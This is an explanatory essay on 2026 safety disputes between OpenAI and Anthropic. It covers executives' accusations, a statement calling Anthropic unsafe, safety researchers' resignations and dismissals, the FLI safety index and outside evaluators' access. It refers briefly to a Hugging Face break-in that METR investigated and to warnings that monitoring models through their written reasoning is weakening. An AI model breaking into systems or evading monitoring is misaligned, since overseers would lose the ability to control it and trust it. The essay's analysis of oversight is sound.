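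Amodei has been just as harsh. After OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, he told his staff in a memo obtained by The Information that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly "safety theater". He also claimed that OpenAI cared about placating its employees while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. He later apologised for the tone. Lawyers could test the claim about safeguards by reading the contract. The claim about motives would be much harder to test, and Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business when he made it.

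In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the belief that AI belongs in the hands of a small elite. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* printed an objection from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called her description a caricature that encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

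Dresser's accusation about revenue was easier to examine. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 and treats the $20 as a cost, while OpenAI would report $80 from a similar sale through Microsoft. Platformer, whose editor discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, explains that accounting rules allow both methods. It also says the $8 billion may be an estimate of how much OpenAI's own reported revenue would grow under Anthropic's method, in which case it wasn't measured from Anthropic's accounts.

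In an interview at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Altman criticised the use of "doomerism" to gain power or control, or to impose a worldview. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he named no company, and in the next sentence he also criticised "blind optimism" that ignores the risks. Given Dresser's memo, it is reasonable to suspect he meant Anthropic. But he offered no evidence that anyone was exaggerating, and later that month he backed Amodei's call to slow down.

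Altman's November remark about Anthropic was fairer than the headline made it look. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked him whether the company was developing AI safely. He answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." The headline, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026), includes only the first half, which sounds like a warning to investors. His full answer suggests that neither company really knows what the other is doing, which is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect both.

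### "Not a safe AI company"

On the same day, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its promise to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

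*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Marcus, Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed.

The signers are varied enough that distrust of Anthropic clearly extends beyond one faction. But they don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and most of the famous ones made their reputations outside AI safety. Some also have business interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

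The first charge is mostly accurate. Amodei concedes the tension in his essay of 30 November, where he uses the Race to the Top to defend Anthropic's strategy. The second charge is right that Anthropic weakened its promise, but the statement is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons in February.

Anthropic's record on legislation is more mixed than the third charge implies. It supported safety laws in three states before drafting a federal bill that would have overridden many others. The statement also accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", a claim about motive that the three charges don't prove.

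The organisers write that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing towards superintelligence. They single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one, so their statement is not evidence that OpenAI is safer.

### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers have left both companies. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some resigned from each within about a week in February. In the autumn, the most public disputes were at OpenAI.

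David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He doesn't think a new rule would be enough, because the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*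 (2026) reports.

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he saw the launches from inside OpenAI, and the company's own account of the summer supports much of what he says. A defender of OpenAI could point out that the company paused training after the break-in, which it would not have done if it cared only about launches.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

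Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and he says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and he says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting, and she still had access after she asked IT to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

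Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the company is still writing the rule, as the three say OpenAI was.

The researchers' technical warning doesn't depend on the answer. They wrote that developers are becoming less able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has publicly called this ability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to keep outside auditors away.

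### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July, seven independent experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas. Coming first meant less than it might seem, because the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI, but both got a C+.

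The experts also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person made the final decision. His answer shows that readers may learn little from a good grade about how customers use a model.

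The Index has other weaknesses. Experts have to turn different kinds of evidence into one grade. They also rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them, so a company with good practices that it never writes down could score worse than one with good documents. The summer edition came out about a week before Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems, so the experts could not take into account the break-in or the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic later found in their own records.

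The institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement against Anthropic. But a bias against frontier companies would probably lower OpenAI's grade too, so it gives little reason to doubt the ranking. Mowshowitz points out that the best available company may still not be good enough, so Tegmark and Aguirre can accept the ranking and sign the statement without contradiction.

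### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Grades would mean more if the graders could look inside the companies. Anthropic described its arrangement for embedded evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
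| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each |
| What they may publish | METR writes its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; other evaluators have more limited rights | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In September, Altman promised outside testers the same access as staff. An "agreed scope" might mean that or much less, depending on each evaluator's terms. But OpenAI did give METR access, which answers the worst fear of the three researchers it dismissed.

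Companies need some power to redact, because a report that explained exactly how to steal a model's weights would make that theft easier. But a company could also label an embarrassing finding confidential. Evaluators could limit this by stating how many passages the company removed and whether the missing material would change their conclusions.

METR now works inside both companies, so it is well placed to notice when one has a safeguard the other lacks. But its independence is limited, because no law requires either company to keep it there, and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement.

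Competitors can also check each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models. Each would have had a business reason to search hard for the other's faults. A rival might exaggerate what it found, but others could repeat the tests if it published its prompts and results.

### Does commercial interest discredit a warning?

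There are good reasons to be suspicious when a company warns about its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic raised the alarm in September while both were preparing to sell shares, and saying a model could threaten the world also makes it sound powerful enough to be worth paying for. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI, which is already helping to kill people. A company can benefit from that distraction even if its warning is true.

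On the other hand, some of the warnings are older than the companies. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Makers of dangerous products have also usually preferred to deny the danger. Warnings can hurt a company's business because they frighten some customers, give lawyers quotations to use in court and encourage governments to regulate.

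An example with invented numbers shows how much weight to give a warning from a company that benefits from making it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. The company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the warning is good for business. After you hear the warning, your estimate should rise to about 14%.

Suppose the company instead delays a profitable model. If it would do that 30% of the time when the danger was real and only 5% of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to 40%. The delay is much better evidence because a company has less reason to fake it. A warning that the company would give whether or not the danger was real should leave your estimate at 10%. People who say that AI must be safe because Altman and Amodei profit from calling it dangerous make the mistake of lowering their estimate.

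The same test applies to reassuring statements. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April, Altman wrote that "the democratic process" should remain more powerful than companies. Yet OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill on safety standards and backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for serious harm, provided they published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Lobbying is a legitimate part of the democratic process, but a company gives up little by supporting democratic control in general while opposing particular limits on itself. OpenAI's later support for extending California's law is better evidence that it accepts such control.

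Someone who trusts neither company can still check many of the claims in the dispute. A reader can compare Anthropic's safety policy before and after February, and an investor can read in its prospectus how it counts revenue. Researchers can test whether a public model refuses a dangerous request. Evaluators can confirm whether training stopped during a pause. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of what happened in July against its own server records.

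Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or Huang's estimate of 0% in this way, or find out whether Amodei would give up power if he had it. On those questions people have to judge the arguments, and knowing who profits from an answer doesn't tell them whether it is correct.
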